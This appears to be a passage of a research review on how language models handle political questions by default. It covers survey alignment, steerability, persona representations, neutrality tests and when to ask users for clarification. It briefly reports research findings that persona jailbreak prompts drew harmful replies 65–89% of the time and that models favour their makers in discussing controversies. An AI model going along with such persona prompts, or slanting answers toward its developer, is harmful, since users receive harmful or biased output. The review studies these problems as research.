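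The conflict with the 2023 result has several possible causes. Durmus and colleagues tested one older model and used its own translations of the questions, which native speakers checked, whereas Liu and colleagues used the official translated questionnaires. The two teams also elicited the answers differently, which matters a great deal.

If the newer result holds, the language of a question steers the answer, though the user probably did not intend it to. Someone who asks about taxes in Chinese may live in Singapore or Canada, and has not asked for the typical view of people in China. The product would then have no single default, because M(x, ∅) would vary with the language of x.

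### Describing a distribution and producing it

A model can accurately describe how a group divides on a question and still fail to reproduce that division in its answers. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) demonstrated this with a biased coin. They told a model the probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to "H" and "T" were far from the ones in the prompt. It came much closer when it wrote out a sequence of 30 flips or stated the percentages.

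They found the same pattern with opinions. They measured error as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. GPT-4's error was 0.229 when it stated percentages and 0.550 when the researchers read the probabilities of the option letters. A uniform guess would have had an error of 0.363. Earlier studies had used letter probabilities, and by that method GPT-4 did worse than a uniform guess, even though it could describe the groups' opinions fairly well by stating percentages.

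*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) measures a model's knowledge distribution and behavior distribution separately. The knowledge distribution is the set of percentages the model outputs as text. The behavior distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to the option letters, which determine the letter it outputs. The table gives the share of World Values Survey questions on which the two distributions had different most likely answers.

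| Model | Different top answer, no persona | Different top answer, persona |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 43.8% | 39.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.9% | 35.1% |

Without a persona, the top answer in the stated percentages differed from the model's own answer on about three to four questions in ten. Adding a persona hardly changed this. On a scale from 0 (everything on one option) to 1 (an even spread), human opinion averaged 0.77. With a persona, the stated percentages scored between 0.83 and 0.87, and the letter probabilities between 0.17 and 0.51. The model's own answers were more concentrated than the opinions they stood for, as the training calculations would suggest.

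The paper also shows that flat stated percentages can mislead. Of the 66 countries and regions, Mongolia was the second-closest match to the percentages OLMo-3.1-32B gave with no persona, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Opinion in Mongolia is spread almost evenly over the options, so any flat distribution scores well there, just as the random model scored well in the tax example.

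As a remedy, the researchers mix the two distributions, with a weight w on behavior:

D = w · D_behavior + (1 − w) · D_knowledge

If a model would answer "yes" with 95% probability but says that 40% of people would, giving its own answer a weight of 0.2 and the stated percentage a weight of 0.8 puts "yes" at 51%. This keeps "yes" as the top answer but leaves opinion almost evenly split. Over six models and three datasets, the mixture agreed with the model's top answer 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the stated percentages alone, but its distance from human opinion rose from 28.8% to 33.8%. In OLMo's ranking, Mongolia fell from second to tenth. The mixture describes the model better but doesn't change the answers users receive.

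These findings change how to read the scores for GPT-5 and the other newer models, which came from stated percentages. They also raise a question about what "no persona" means. The prompts in *Speak vs. Know* follow Meister and colleagues, and tell the model to "express the distribution based on your understanding of how humans may respond". The unsteered version leaves out the phrase that names a group, so the model is predicting how an unnamed public would answer. The 2025 study by Liu and colleagues took its format from the same source, so its unsteered scores probably show which public the models default to when the prompt doesn't specify one. This is different from measuring the answer a model gives when a user asks for its view on taxes.

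Even studies that include a no-persona condition may leave it out of their headline results. Meister and colleagues included one, but their model rankings average only over the steered conditions. Liu and colleagues fitted their mixture only with steering, because an unsteered model returns the same distribution for every group. The most direct survey evidence on the default is still the letter probabilities from the two 2023 studies, which tested models that are now several generations old.

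### Moving away from the default in each direction

*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) measures how far steering moves a model's answers, whereas survey scores show how close the answers get to a group's. The researchers asked six small open models whether they would say statements that express a trait or its opposite, for 32 traits such as agreeableness and political liberalism. A model's answers without steering form its base profile. The researchers then put one or more statements into the system prompt as principles to follow, first in favour of the trait and then against it, and asked again.

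The steerability index for the direction of more of the trait is

γ⁺ = [W(p, p̂⁺) − W(p⁺, p̂⁺)] / W(p̂⁺, p̂⁻)

where p is the base profile, p⁺ is the steered profile, and p̂⁺ and p̂⁻ are the profiles of a model that always answers for the trait or always against it. The top line measures how much closer steering has brought the model to one extreme, and the bottom line is the length of the whole scale. Roughly, if a model expresses a trait in 60% of its answers by default and in 80% after steering, the index is 0.2.

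The models moved farther in one direction than in the other. These are the average absolute shifts on personality traits after a single steering statement.

| Model | Towards more of the trait | Towards less of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Granite 7B | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Granite 13B | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Phi-3 medium | 0.23 | 0.45 |

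Miehling and colleagues give two reasons why a model might move less in one direction. Its default may already lie near that end of the scale, or the model may be hard to steer that way even when there is room. The index does not separate these reasons because it divides by the whole scale rather than by the room available. Llama 3 8B moved down by 0.66, so its default must on average have been at least 0.66 above the bottom of the scale, with at most about 0.34 of room above it. It moved up by 0.20, more than half of that room, so much of its asymmetry could come from where it started.

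A user who wants an agreeable model loses nothing if the default is already as agreeable as the model can be. Resistance to steering is a more serious problem because it puts some views out of reach. Adding the two columns roughly measures a model's reach, the distance between its positions when steered up and when steered down. Reach is 0.86 of the scale for Llama 3 8B but only 0.26 for Granite 7B, which stayed close to its default when given one statement, whatever the statement said. More statements generally moved the models further, though not always, and the more advanced models needed fewer. Miehling and colleagues conclude that the default confines a model to a region around it. The evidence for this is strong for Granite 7B but much weaker for the Llama models. All six models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how far a current model can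 move.

### Fixed options and free text

Nearly all these measurements force the model to choose from a list. Santurkar and colleagues caution that opinions measured this way may not carry over to open-ended answers, and Miehling and colleagues raise the same concern about yes-or-no questions. In one example, Miehling and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B whether it often starts arguments and let it answer in free text. It said that it loved to stir the pot when its prompt contained one unfriendly principle, and that it avoided conflict when the principle was kind. With no steering, it replied that it was a digital assistant without personal interactions or opinions, an answer that a yes-or-no format would have turned into a position on the scale.

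The Anthropic model in the 2023 study behaved similarly. Asked about sex between unmarried adults, it chose "depends on the situation" and added that as an AI system it did not make moral judgments. When steered to Russia, it chose "morally unacceptable" and argued for the choice. So steering may change the kind of free-text answer a model gives as well as its content, from declining or describing several views to arguing for one. A multiple-choice test cannot register an Overton answer, because no single option stands for a description of the main positions. Such a test would therefore not show that GPT-4o describes a range of views in almost every reply, as Fisher and colleagues found with open-ended questions.

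Wording is another source of error. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options and varied the examples in their prompts, each model's scores across countries stayed almost the same, with correlations of at least 0.966. But these tests did not cover rephrasing the questions, and language models can be sensitive to rephrasing in ways that people are not.

### The default persona inside the model

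Another approach examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces text, instead of having it choose among answer options. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. In each role, the models answered the same 240 questions, for example about people who take credit for others' work. For the default, the models answered with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". The researchers averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

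The main direction was very similar in all three models, with fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default persona lay 3% of the range from the consultants' end. On the next nine directions it was much nearer the middle, between 27% and 50% of the range from the closest end. The researchers define the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default persona's average activation and the average over the roles. This axis points in nearly the same direction as the main one.

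Across the models, the role most similar to the default was "generalist", and "interpreter" and "synthesizer" were also close. For Gemma and Llama, "zealot" was among the least similar. This fits a default that describes views without taking a side, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers did not choose the roles for their politics, and the axis does not show which answer a model tends to give to a question about taxes.

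Part of the default seems to come from the models' pretraining text. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models, which had no assistant training, along the same axis, the models increasingly described themselves as helpful people such as therapists and consultants. Later training appears to have built the assistant from these characters and added traits such as being an AI.

That training keeps the models only loosely in their default persona. Prompts that assigned a different persona to get a harmful reply succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, against 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. The models also drifted in ordinary conversations with no system prompt. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the default persona when the topic was coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like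 conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis. Someone in distress who has stated no values may therefore get a different persona from the one that answers a single-turn survey question. The researchers measured drift in persona and harmful behavior, so their results don't show whether political answers drift too.

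Steered personas seem to share some of the default's internal machinery for representing preferences. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained a simple predictor on Gemma-3-27B's activations to tell which tasks the model prefers when it has no persona prompt. They then applied it to the same model playing other personas, including an evil one whose preferences correlated slightly negatively with the default's (−0.15). The predictor's output still correlated modestly with the evil persona's own preferences (0.24). However, they found no clear evidence that a single underlying set of preferences pulls every persona towards it.

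A developer can tie a model more tightly to its default. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which monitors the model's position h · v along the axis v and, whenever it falls below a threshold τ, adds back the shortfall:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the threshold is 5 and the position is 2, the correction adds 3 units of v. If the position is 5 or above, it adds nothing. Capping at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful replies to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. None of those tests measures whether a capped model can still adopt a viewpoint on request. In a separate experiment, pushing the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to adopt other personas, so a cap that prevents this movement might make a steerable model harder to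 steer.

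## What majority, average and neutral defaults each count

Survey scores measure how closely a default matches a group's opinions, but they do not show which group it should match, or whether it should match any. Suppose 60% of a country's adults want higher taxes on the wealthy, 30% oppose them and 10% are undecided. A developer who knew these figures could still choose among very different defaults.

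| Default | Answer to the tax question | Whose views count |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | "Yes", every time | The 60% |
| Average | A small increase | Everyone, by their position on a scale |
| Distributional | "Yes" in 60% of conversations, "no" in 30%, unsure in 10% | Everyone, in proportion to numbers |
| Overton | Every reasonable position in one answer | Each position once |
| Balanced | The case for and the case against | The two main sides, equally |
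| Declining | No position | Nobody's, on this question |
| Developer's view | Whatever the developer concludes | The developer's |

### What each default does with the minority

Under a majority default, the model argues for higher taxes whether 51% or 95% of people want them. The developer must also decide whether to count undecided people. If 48% were for, 42% against and 10% undecided, "yes" would have a majority only if the undecided were left out. Training on pooled preferences does not reliably produce this default, because it ranks answers by Borda count, which can put a compromise ahead of the answer most people prefer.

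Averaging opinions requires turning them into numbers. If 60% are for an increase, 10% are undecided and 30% are against, and these answers are scored +1, 0 and −1, the mean is 0.3. A model might express that as support for a small increase, even if nobody wants a small increase. The mean also depends on the size of the change people want. If supporters want to add 10 percentage points to the top rate, opponents want to cut it by 5, and the undecided would leave it alone, the mean is a rise of 4.5 points. If supporters want 20 points instead, the mean becomes 10.5, although nobody has changed sides. Opponents lower the mean, but users never hear their reasons. "The average person" can also mean the person in the middle of the ranking, who is a supporter when 60% are in favor.

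A distributional default lets users hear the opponents' reasons in 30% of conversations. *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026) counts only reasonable answers, so someone has to remove the unreasonable ones as well as choose the population. Each user sees only one answer and may not realize that another user would get the opposite one. If users divide in the same way as the population, 46% of them get the view they already hold (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), compared with 60% under the majority default. Shetty and colleagues suggest this kind of model for tasks such as simulating a society. It is less suited to giving advice.

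An Overton default includes the opponents' case in every answer if it falls within the window. Sorensen and colleagues admit any view that a significant part of the population would agree with, so the view of the 30% qualifies. Shetty and colleagues define a reasonable answer as one that reflects a solution the majority would agree on. Read literally, this definition excludes the opponents' view. The definition makes more sense if the majority only has to accept a view as reasonable, but the majority still decides which minority views users hear.

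A model's training also limits which positions it will express. *POW* (2025) mapped these limits by telling models to adopt extreme ideological personas and recording which positions they still would not express. Training may also unintentionally push models towards Overton answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* compares models' answers to open-ended questions before and after alignment training. After training, the models gave longer responses that combined points previously spread over several samples.

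A balanced default selects two opposing sides and argues for each. It protects the 30% well but gives at most a closing sentence to the undecided 10% and anyone with a third proposal. Declining to answer treats all three groups equally because it helps none of them.

A developer that uses its own considered view as the default can weigh evidence and argument as well as popularity, so a minority with the better case could prevail. But this gives one organization all the weight, even on questions where it has an interest. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discuss their own makers' controversies more favorably than those of other companies. That finding does not directly cover taxes, but the owners of AI companies have an obvious stake in how governments tax the wealthy. The political scientist Andrew Hall argues in his newsletter,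 *AI's Political Architecture*, that technology executives effectively decide their models' ideological direction until better tools exist.

### Equal space and space in proportion to support

An answer that presents several views must also give each a length. The table divides 300 words in three ways.

| Division of 300 words | For (60%) | Against (30%) | Undecided (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, two sides | 150 | 150 | 0 |
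| Equal, three positions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| In proportion to support | 180 | 90 | 30 |

If the two positions get equal space, there are twice as many words per opponent as per supporter. Counting people equally means dividing the space in proportion to the number on each side, which gives three words for every percentage point.

Under an equal-space rule, each side's share depends on how the developer counts positions. If the model presents a higher income tax and a tax on wealth as separate proposals, supporters of higher taxes have two positions to the opponents' one and get 200 of the 300 words. Under the proportional rule, they still get 180. But the proportional rule gives a view held by 3% of people only nine words, which is too few to explain it. Readers may also mistake popularity for merit, because the more popular view gets the more developed argument. A model can avoid this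 by giving each side equal space and stating how much support each has.

### From one country to the world

A company with users in many countries might use the world as its reference population. Suppose 35% of people worldwide support higher taxes on the wealthy, 45% oppose them, 5% are undecided, and 15% believe that the rich owe a religious levy to the poor instead of a tax. Almost nobody in the original country holds this last view.

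| Default | Answer for the country | Answer for the world |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | "Yes" | No majority, though "no" has the most support |
| Average | +0.3, a small increase | −0.1, slightly against, if levy supporters count as 0 |
| Distributional | 60% "yes", 30% "no", 10% unsure | 35% "yes", 45% "no", 5% unsure, 15% levy |
| Overton | Three positions | Four positions |
| Balanced, equal space | For and against | For and against |
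| Balanced, proportional space | Two-thirds of the space for, one-third against | 44% of the space for, 56% against |
| Declining | No position | No position |
| Developer's view | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The balanced answer, which gives each side equal space, stays the same only because the developer kept the same two sides. If levy supporters had made up 40% of the world's population, leaving them out would be hard to defend.

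The word "world" also leaves open how to weight countries. Suppose 60% of people support the tax in a country of 10 million, and 30% support it in a country of 90 million. Support across the two countries is 33% if each person counts equally and 45% if each country does. People are also answering somewhat different questions, because "higher" depends on each country's current rates.

Wu and Bodhwani suggest letting the Overton window vary with the reference group instead of assuming one universal set of views. For political tests, *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) similarly defines the two sides in each country using social media posts from ruling and opposition politicians. This method avoids applying American party divisions everywhere, but it cannot represent a view that neither side's politicians express.

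### Whether neutrality avoids aggregation

A developer who chooses a neutral default still needs a rule for deciding which questions call for neutrality. They might prefer this default because it seems to avoid combining people's opinions, and opinion could indeed move from 60–30 to 45–45 without changing a balanced answer or a refusal. But few people would want a balanced answer on whether slavery is wrong, partly because almost everyone agrees. A rule such as "stay neutral if at least 10% of people disagree" aggregates many people's judgments into one output. The developer could use their own judgment instead of that threshold, but then their view decides which questions are open.

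Neutrality makes the answer depend less on how many people are on each side, but it requires someone to decide which disagreements count and how to group individual opinions into sides.

Fisher and colleagues go further and argue that neutrality is impossible. They say that moderation is itself a position, that inaction helps the stronger side, and that nobody can fully verify neutrality, since its consequences are uncertain and a decision-maker's intentions are hidden. Their technical reasons are that training text and annotators carry political biases, and that a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased response because text generation is partly random.

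The technical arguments against full neutrality are weaker than the philosophical ones. They show only that current methods leave some bias, and the researchers call removing it an unsolved problem. The philosophical arguments rule out a default that favors no value, but neutrality comes in degrees, so Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate it.

| Approximation | Applied to the tax question | Main drawback |
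|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users get no help, and may miss information they need |
| Avoidance | It gives the current top rate without saying whether it should rise | Stating the figure can look like approval |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Answers are long, and "reasonable" is contentious |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as one-sided | The answer can still influence people |
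| Uniform neutrality | It gives every user the same answer | That answer may be biased |
| Reflective neutrality | It matches the user's politics | Users hear fewer opposing views |
| System transparency | The company publishes the model's political leanings | Informed users can still be swayed |
| Neutrality through diversity | Different companies' models take different sides | Users must compare systems that contradict one another |

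Reflective neutrality cannot serve as a default, because a user who has specified no values gives the model nothing to reflect. Uniform neutrality is possible but barely constrains the content of answers, since a model that told everyone "yes" would satisfy it. Diversity works only if the available models differ. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites work in which Röttger and colleagues found consistent and convergent political bias across providers, so users cannot yet rely on the market to offer models whose biases offset each other.

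To make systems more transparent, Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would describe a model's leanings on, for example, economic and social questions, with separate labels for different countries and languages. They leave open who should decide what the labels include.

### False balance, silence and autonomy

Critics of balanced answers object that equal treatment can make a weak position look as credible as a strong one. Fisher and colleagues list this "both-sidesism" among the drawbacks of reasonable pluralism, and Shetty and colleagues warn that a badly defined Overton window leads to false balance.

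Fisher and colleagues turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions that they judged a model should answer directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its responses and avoided the question in 16.7%. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time. The habit of presenting several viewpoints or avoiding an answer, which suits tax policy, can thus extend to questions that the evaluators consider closed, although deciding which questions are closed is itself a value judgment.

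Defenders of balance can limit it to disagreements about values. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) study questions such as whether people favor carbon taxes, but leave out factual ones such as whether the climate is changing. The question of whether to raise the top tax rate involves both facts and values. Evidence bears on whether a higher rate drives rich people abroad, but how much reducing inequality matters is a value judgment. A balanced answer could report the evidence once and then explain how each side weighs it.

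This reply does not satisfy people who think a question of values has a correct answer. After reading a balanced answer on school vouchers, which pay for private schooling with public money, one participant in the study wrote, "There are not two sides of this coin". Someone who feels that way about taxing the wealthy will see any balanced answer as a concession to the wrong side.

Another objection is that silence favors the status quo. On the tax question, this conflates two kinds of advantage. Opponents benefit from existing law, because taxes stay where they are until a government acts, while supporters have a two-to-one majority in public opinion. A model that declines to answer leaves both advantages in place. If it argues for the increase, it works against existing law but adds to the majority. The objection is strongest where one side has more money or access to media, since a model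 that explained the weaker side's case could have narrowed the gap. That supports giving a balanced answer rather than refusing, but it does not show that the model should take a side.

Fisher and colleagues also note that if a model refuses requests from only one side, the system as a whole becomes biased even though each refusal is neutral.

The main argument for balance is that it leaves the decision to the user. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) argues that a model which persuades more effectively for one side, or refuses to engage with some arguments, fails to respect the user's independence. Fisher and colleagues add that reasonable people disagree and that it is hard to know which view is best. They also give reasons against balance, including that people may prefer a model with opinions and that presenting every view can overwhelm them.

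Stray and colleagues argue more practically that people in conflict benefit from a source of information they all trust, and that an assistant that takes sides will lose the trust of those it opposes. They claim only that some widely used AI systems should be neutral, not all of them. They also appeal to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which asks people to choose rules without knowing their own position in society. In a country that divides 60–30, however, someone behind the veil who cared only about hearing their own view would choose the majority default, since they would probably belong to the 60%. The argument supports neutrality if that person worries more about being in the minority, or if supporters lose little by hearing both sides, which researchers can measure.

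### Company tests of political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in wording. GPT-5 thinking, a version of OpenAI's own model, grades each response for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
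- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when several legitimate views exist
- refusing to discuss politics without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. All the models did well on neutral prompts and worse on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal prompts had the largest effect.

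OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that under 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes responses to non-political requests, such as those for recipes and computer code. If one response in a thousand were about politics (an invented figure), an overall rate of 0.01% would mean bias in 10% of political responses. The test also leaves out web search, and its detailed results cover only American English. Even the reference answers used to check the grader do not score zero for bias. OpenAI wrote those answers and the grading rules, so the test measures closeness to OpenAI's idea of objectivity.

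Anthropic tests whether a model treats opposite requests alike, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One pair asks the model to argue for the Democratic and the Republican positions on healthcare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether both requests get equally good help, whether the responses acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refuses.

| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledges opposing views |
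|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | not given |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | not given |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

The gap between the columns for Claude shows that a model scores well on even-handedness if it writes an excellent one-sided essay for each party, even though neither reader sees the other side. Many of the prompts ask for a particular position, so the test measures whether a model can be steered equally well in both directions more than it measures the model's default. The opinion prompts, such as "would you support…", are closer to the unsteered case.

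The comparison between companies is also uneven. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results. AI Productivity reports April 2026 scores of 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Claude Opus 4.7, so newer models have little room left to improve.

Both companies use language models as graders. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. This agreement does not prove the models right, because they may share a bias. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked models to place news articles on the political spectrum. The models often labeled neutral articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2% of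 far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Classifying articles is a different task from grading a chatbot, but a grader that misjudges the political center could rate a slanted answer as even-handed.

### Asking people to judge the answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall avoided this problem by asking Americans to compare responses from 24 models on 30 political topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people, who did not know which model wrote each response. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views. They perceived Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford's business school, people saw nearly every model's response as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

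Adding a short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans. The models could therefore give answers that people found more neutral, but did not do so by default. Perceived slant is an incomplete measure of a default, because a refusal or a vague reply could seem neutral without being helpful.

Stray and colleagues deal with this by measuring approval on each side of an issue. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' average approval of a response y, from 0 to 1. The researchers first keep only the responses on the Pareto frontier, meaning those for which no alternative raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. From these they choose the response with the smallest gap:

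y* = argmin |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

They call this maximum equal approval. The two sides count equally whatever their size, so the 30% have as much influence as the 60%. The undecided belong to neither side and have no influence unless the developer treats them as a third group. The researchers also mention an alternative that would make approval proportional to each side's size.

The study used prompts from Reddit posts on 20 contested American issues, such as taxing the wealthy, to generate 1,600 responses. These included five models' default responses, as well as responses in which GPT 5.4 was told to argue for each side or to be balanced. The balanced responses had a short paragraph for each side and a sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. The raters were 7,434 Americans, who stated their own positions and rated four responses each.

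| Response | Approval, liberal side | Approval, conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GPT 5.4, liberal side | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| GPT 5.4, conservative side | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.69 | 0.68 |

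GPT 5.4's default and balanced responses give the cleanest comparison because the same model wrote both. Conservative approval was 0.08 higher for the balanced response than for the default, and liberal approval was 0.03 lower. Approval of Grok's default was almost as even across the two sides as approval of the balanced response, but both sides liked it less, and it reached the Pareto frontier on only 5% of issues. The balanced response came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of issues, and no other response did so on more than 15%.

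By these averages, if liberals outnumber conservatives two to one, as supporters outnumber opponents in the tax example, the liberal response gets an overall approval of 0.66 and the balanced one 0.69. Compared with the balanced response, taking a side raises approval by only about 0.06 among people on that side and lowers it by about 0.21 among people on the other. The majority's answer would get higher overall approval only if the majority made up more than about 78% of those with a position. Someone behind the veil of ignorance could therefore prefer balance simply to maximize their expected approval.

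The figures vary widely by issue. On abortion, approval among conservatives was 26 points lower for the balanced response than for the conservative one. Approval was also lower when the prompt was emotionally charged, which agrees with OpenAI's result from a very different method. All participants were American, and approval does not establish accuracy, since people can like a fair-sounding answer that contains factual errors.

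Stray and colleagues criticize the company tests for considering only the American liberal–conservative divide and for not rigorously defining terms such as "balance". They also call the tests proprietary, but Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions.

### How much of the range an Overton answer covers

Two sides may not be enough. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measure how many of the views in the Overton window an answer represents:

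Coverage(M, x) = (number of views in W(x) that the response represents) / |W(x)|

To find the views, the researchers have participants write short opinions and vote on one another's, then group people who vote alike. A response covers a view if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 for how well it represents them. The basic score counts every view equally, and a weighted version counts each view by how many people hold it. On the tax question, "yes" alone would score 0.33 unweighted and 0.60 weighted, while an answer that gives the cases for and against would score 0.67 and 0.90. Choosing between the two scores is again a choice between treating positions equally and treating people equally.

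In the study, 1,208 Americans rated eight models on 60 questions. The models' average coverage was between 0.35 and 0.41, and the mean weighted score was 0.48. Representing only the largest group on each question would have produced a weighted score of 0.524, higher than seven of the eight models. This suggests that many responses mentioned several views without satisfying the people who held them, though the researchers note that ratings may vary more within large groups. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models represented it raised coverage only to 0.687.

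For the seven models that also appear in the study by Westwood and his colleagues, those with greater coverage tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41), though with so few models this could easily be chance. It is still plausible that the two measures differ, because a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most views. Stray and colleagues also point out that the coverage score never falls when a model adds another view, even though readers may dislike the addition or the extra length.

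Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can also appear more pluralistic by generating views that nobody holds. It can also cover the topics people discuss without representing their opinions on them. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares book reviews by people and by models. Gemini 2.5, when prompted with personas, covered 98% of the topics in the human reviews, but all the models covered considerably fewer of the perspectives on those topics.

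Because surveys are expensive, researchers also use language models to estimate coverage. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that their automated version ranked models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.88. The estimates can depend on the grading prompt. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models to give a wider range of views, modifies the prompt because the original did not suit such answers well. The paper describes this as an adjusted setting, not a replacement for the original benchmark.

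A model that covers many views by default may stop doing so during a conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks real people's written opinions into claims and checks how many of those claims a model's answer includes. Coverage fell systematically once the user revealed a belief. So a user who asks whether to tax the wealthy and mentions being in favor may see fewer arguments against it, even without asking the model to leave them out.

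## Asking the user or inferring values from context

The defaults compared so far all treat the user's values as unknown. A model could instead ask about them before it answers, or guess them from cues such as the user's job, dialect or earlier conversations. Asking takes the user's time, while a wrong guess may go unnoticed.

### When a question is worth asking

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something first. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use it to decide when a language model should ask a question. The model starts with a belief b, which gives a probability to each thing θ that the user might want. U(θ, a) is the worth of action a to a user who wants θ. Without asking, the best the model can expect is

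V(b) = max_a Σ_θ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

A question q gets the answer y with probability p(y), and the belief then becomes b_y. The value of the question is

VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

The model should ask if this exceeds c, the cost to the user of reading and answering the question.

Suppose that 60% of users favor higher taxes on the wealthy and 40% oppose them. One user asks out of curiosity whether these taxes should rise. An answer that argues from the user's own values is worth 1, one that argues from the opposite values is worth 0, and a balanced answer is worth 0.8 to everyone. Another user tells the model to email their representative about the tax. An email on the right side is worth 10, one on the wrong side 0, and a balanced one only 2, because it asks the representative for nothing. A question costs either user 0.3. (All these numbers are invented.)

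| | Curious question | Email to a representative |
|---|---|---|
| Argue for the tax | 0.6 | 6 |
| Argue against it | 0.4 | 4 |
| Balanced | 0.8 | 2 |
| Best result without asking | 0.8 | 6 |
| Result after asking | 1 | 10 |
| Gain from asking | 0.2 | 4 |
| Cost of asking | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Decision | Answer | Ask |

The model answers the curious user without asking first because a balanced answer already serves everyone fairly well. If a balanced answer were worth only 0.5, the best result without asking would be 0.6. Asking would then gain 0.4, so the model should ask.

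High stakes do not always justify a question. If the second user's earlier messages made it 98% likely that they favor the tax, sending the email without asking would be worth 9.8, and asking would gain only 0.2, too little to make it worthwhile. But if an email on the wrong side were worth −20 because of the damage it did, the expected value of not asking would fall to 9.4, and the model should ask. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) likewise predicts that uncertainty matters most when mistakes would do the most harm, using expected regret, the loss to expect from acting now instead of with full information.

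The user may also be able to correct a mistake, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this in the calculation. Suppose the model shows the user a draft of the email instead of sending it. Asking first is worth 10 − 0.3, or 9.7. If the model drafts an email supporting the tax, and the 40% of users who disagree each lose 0.5 by correcting it, the draft is worth 10 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 9.8 on average, so the model should draft first. If they each lose 1, the draft is worth 9.6 and the model should ask first. This assumes users notice when a draft is wrong.

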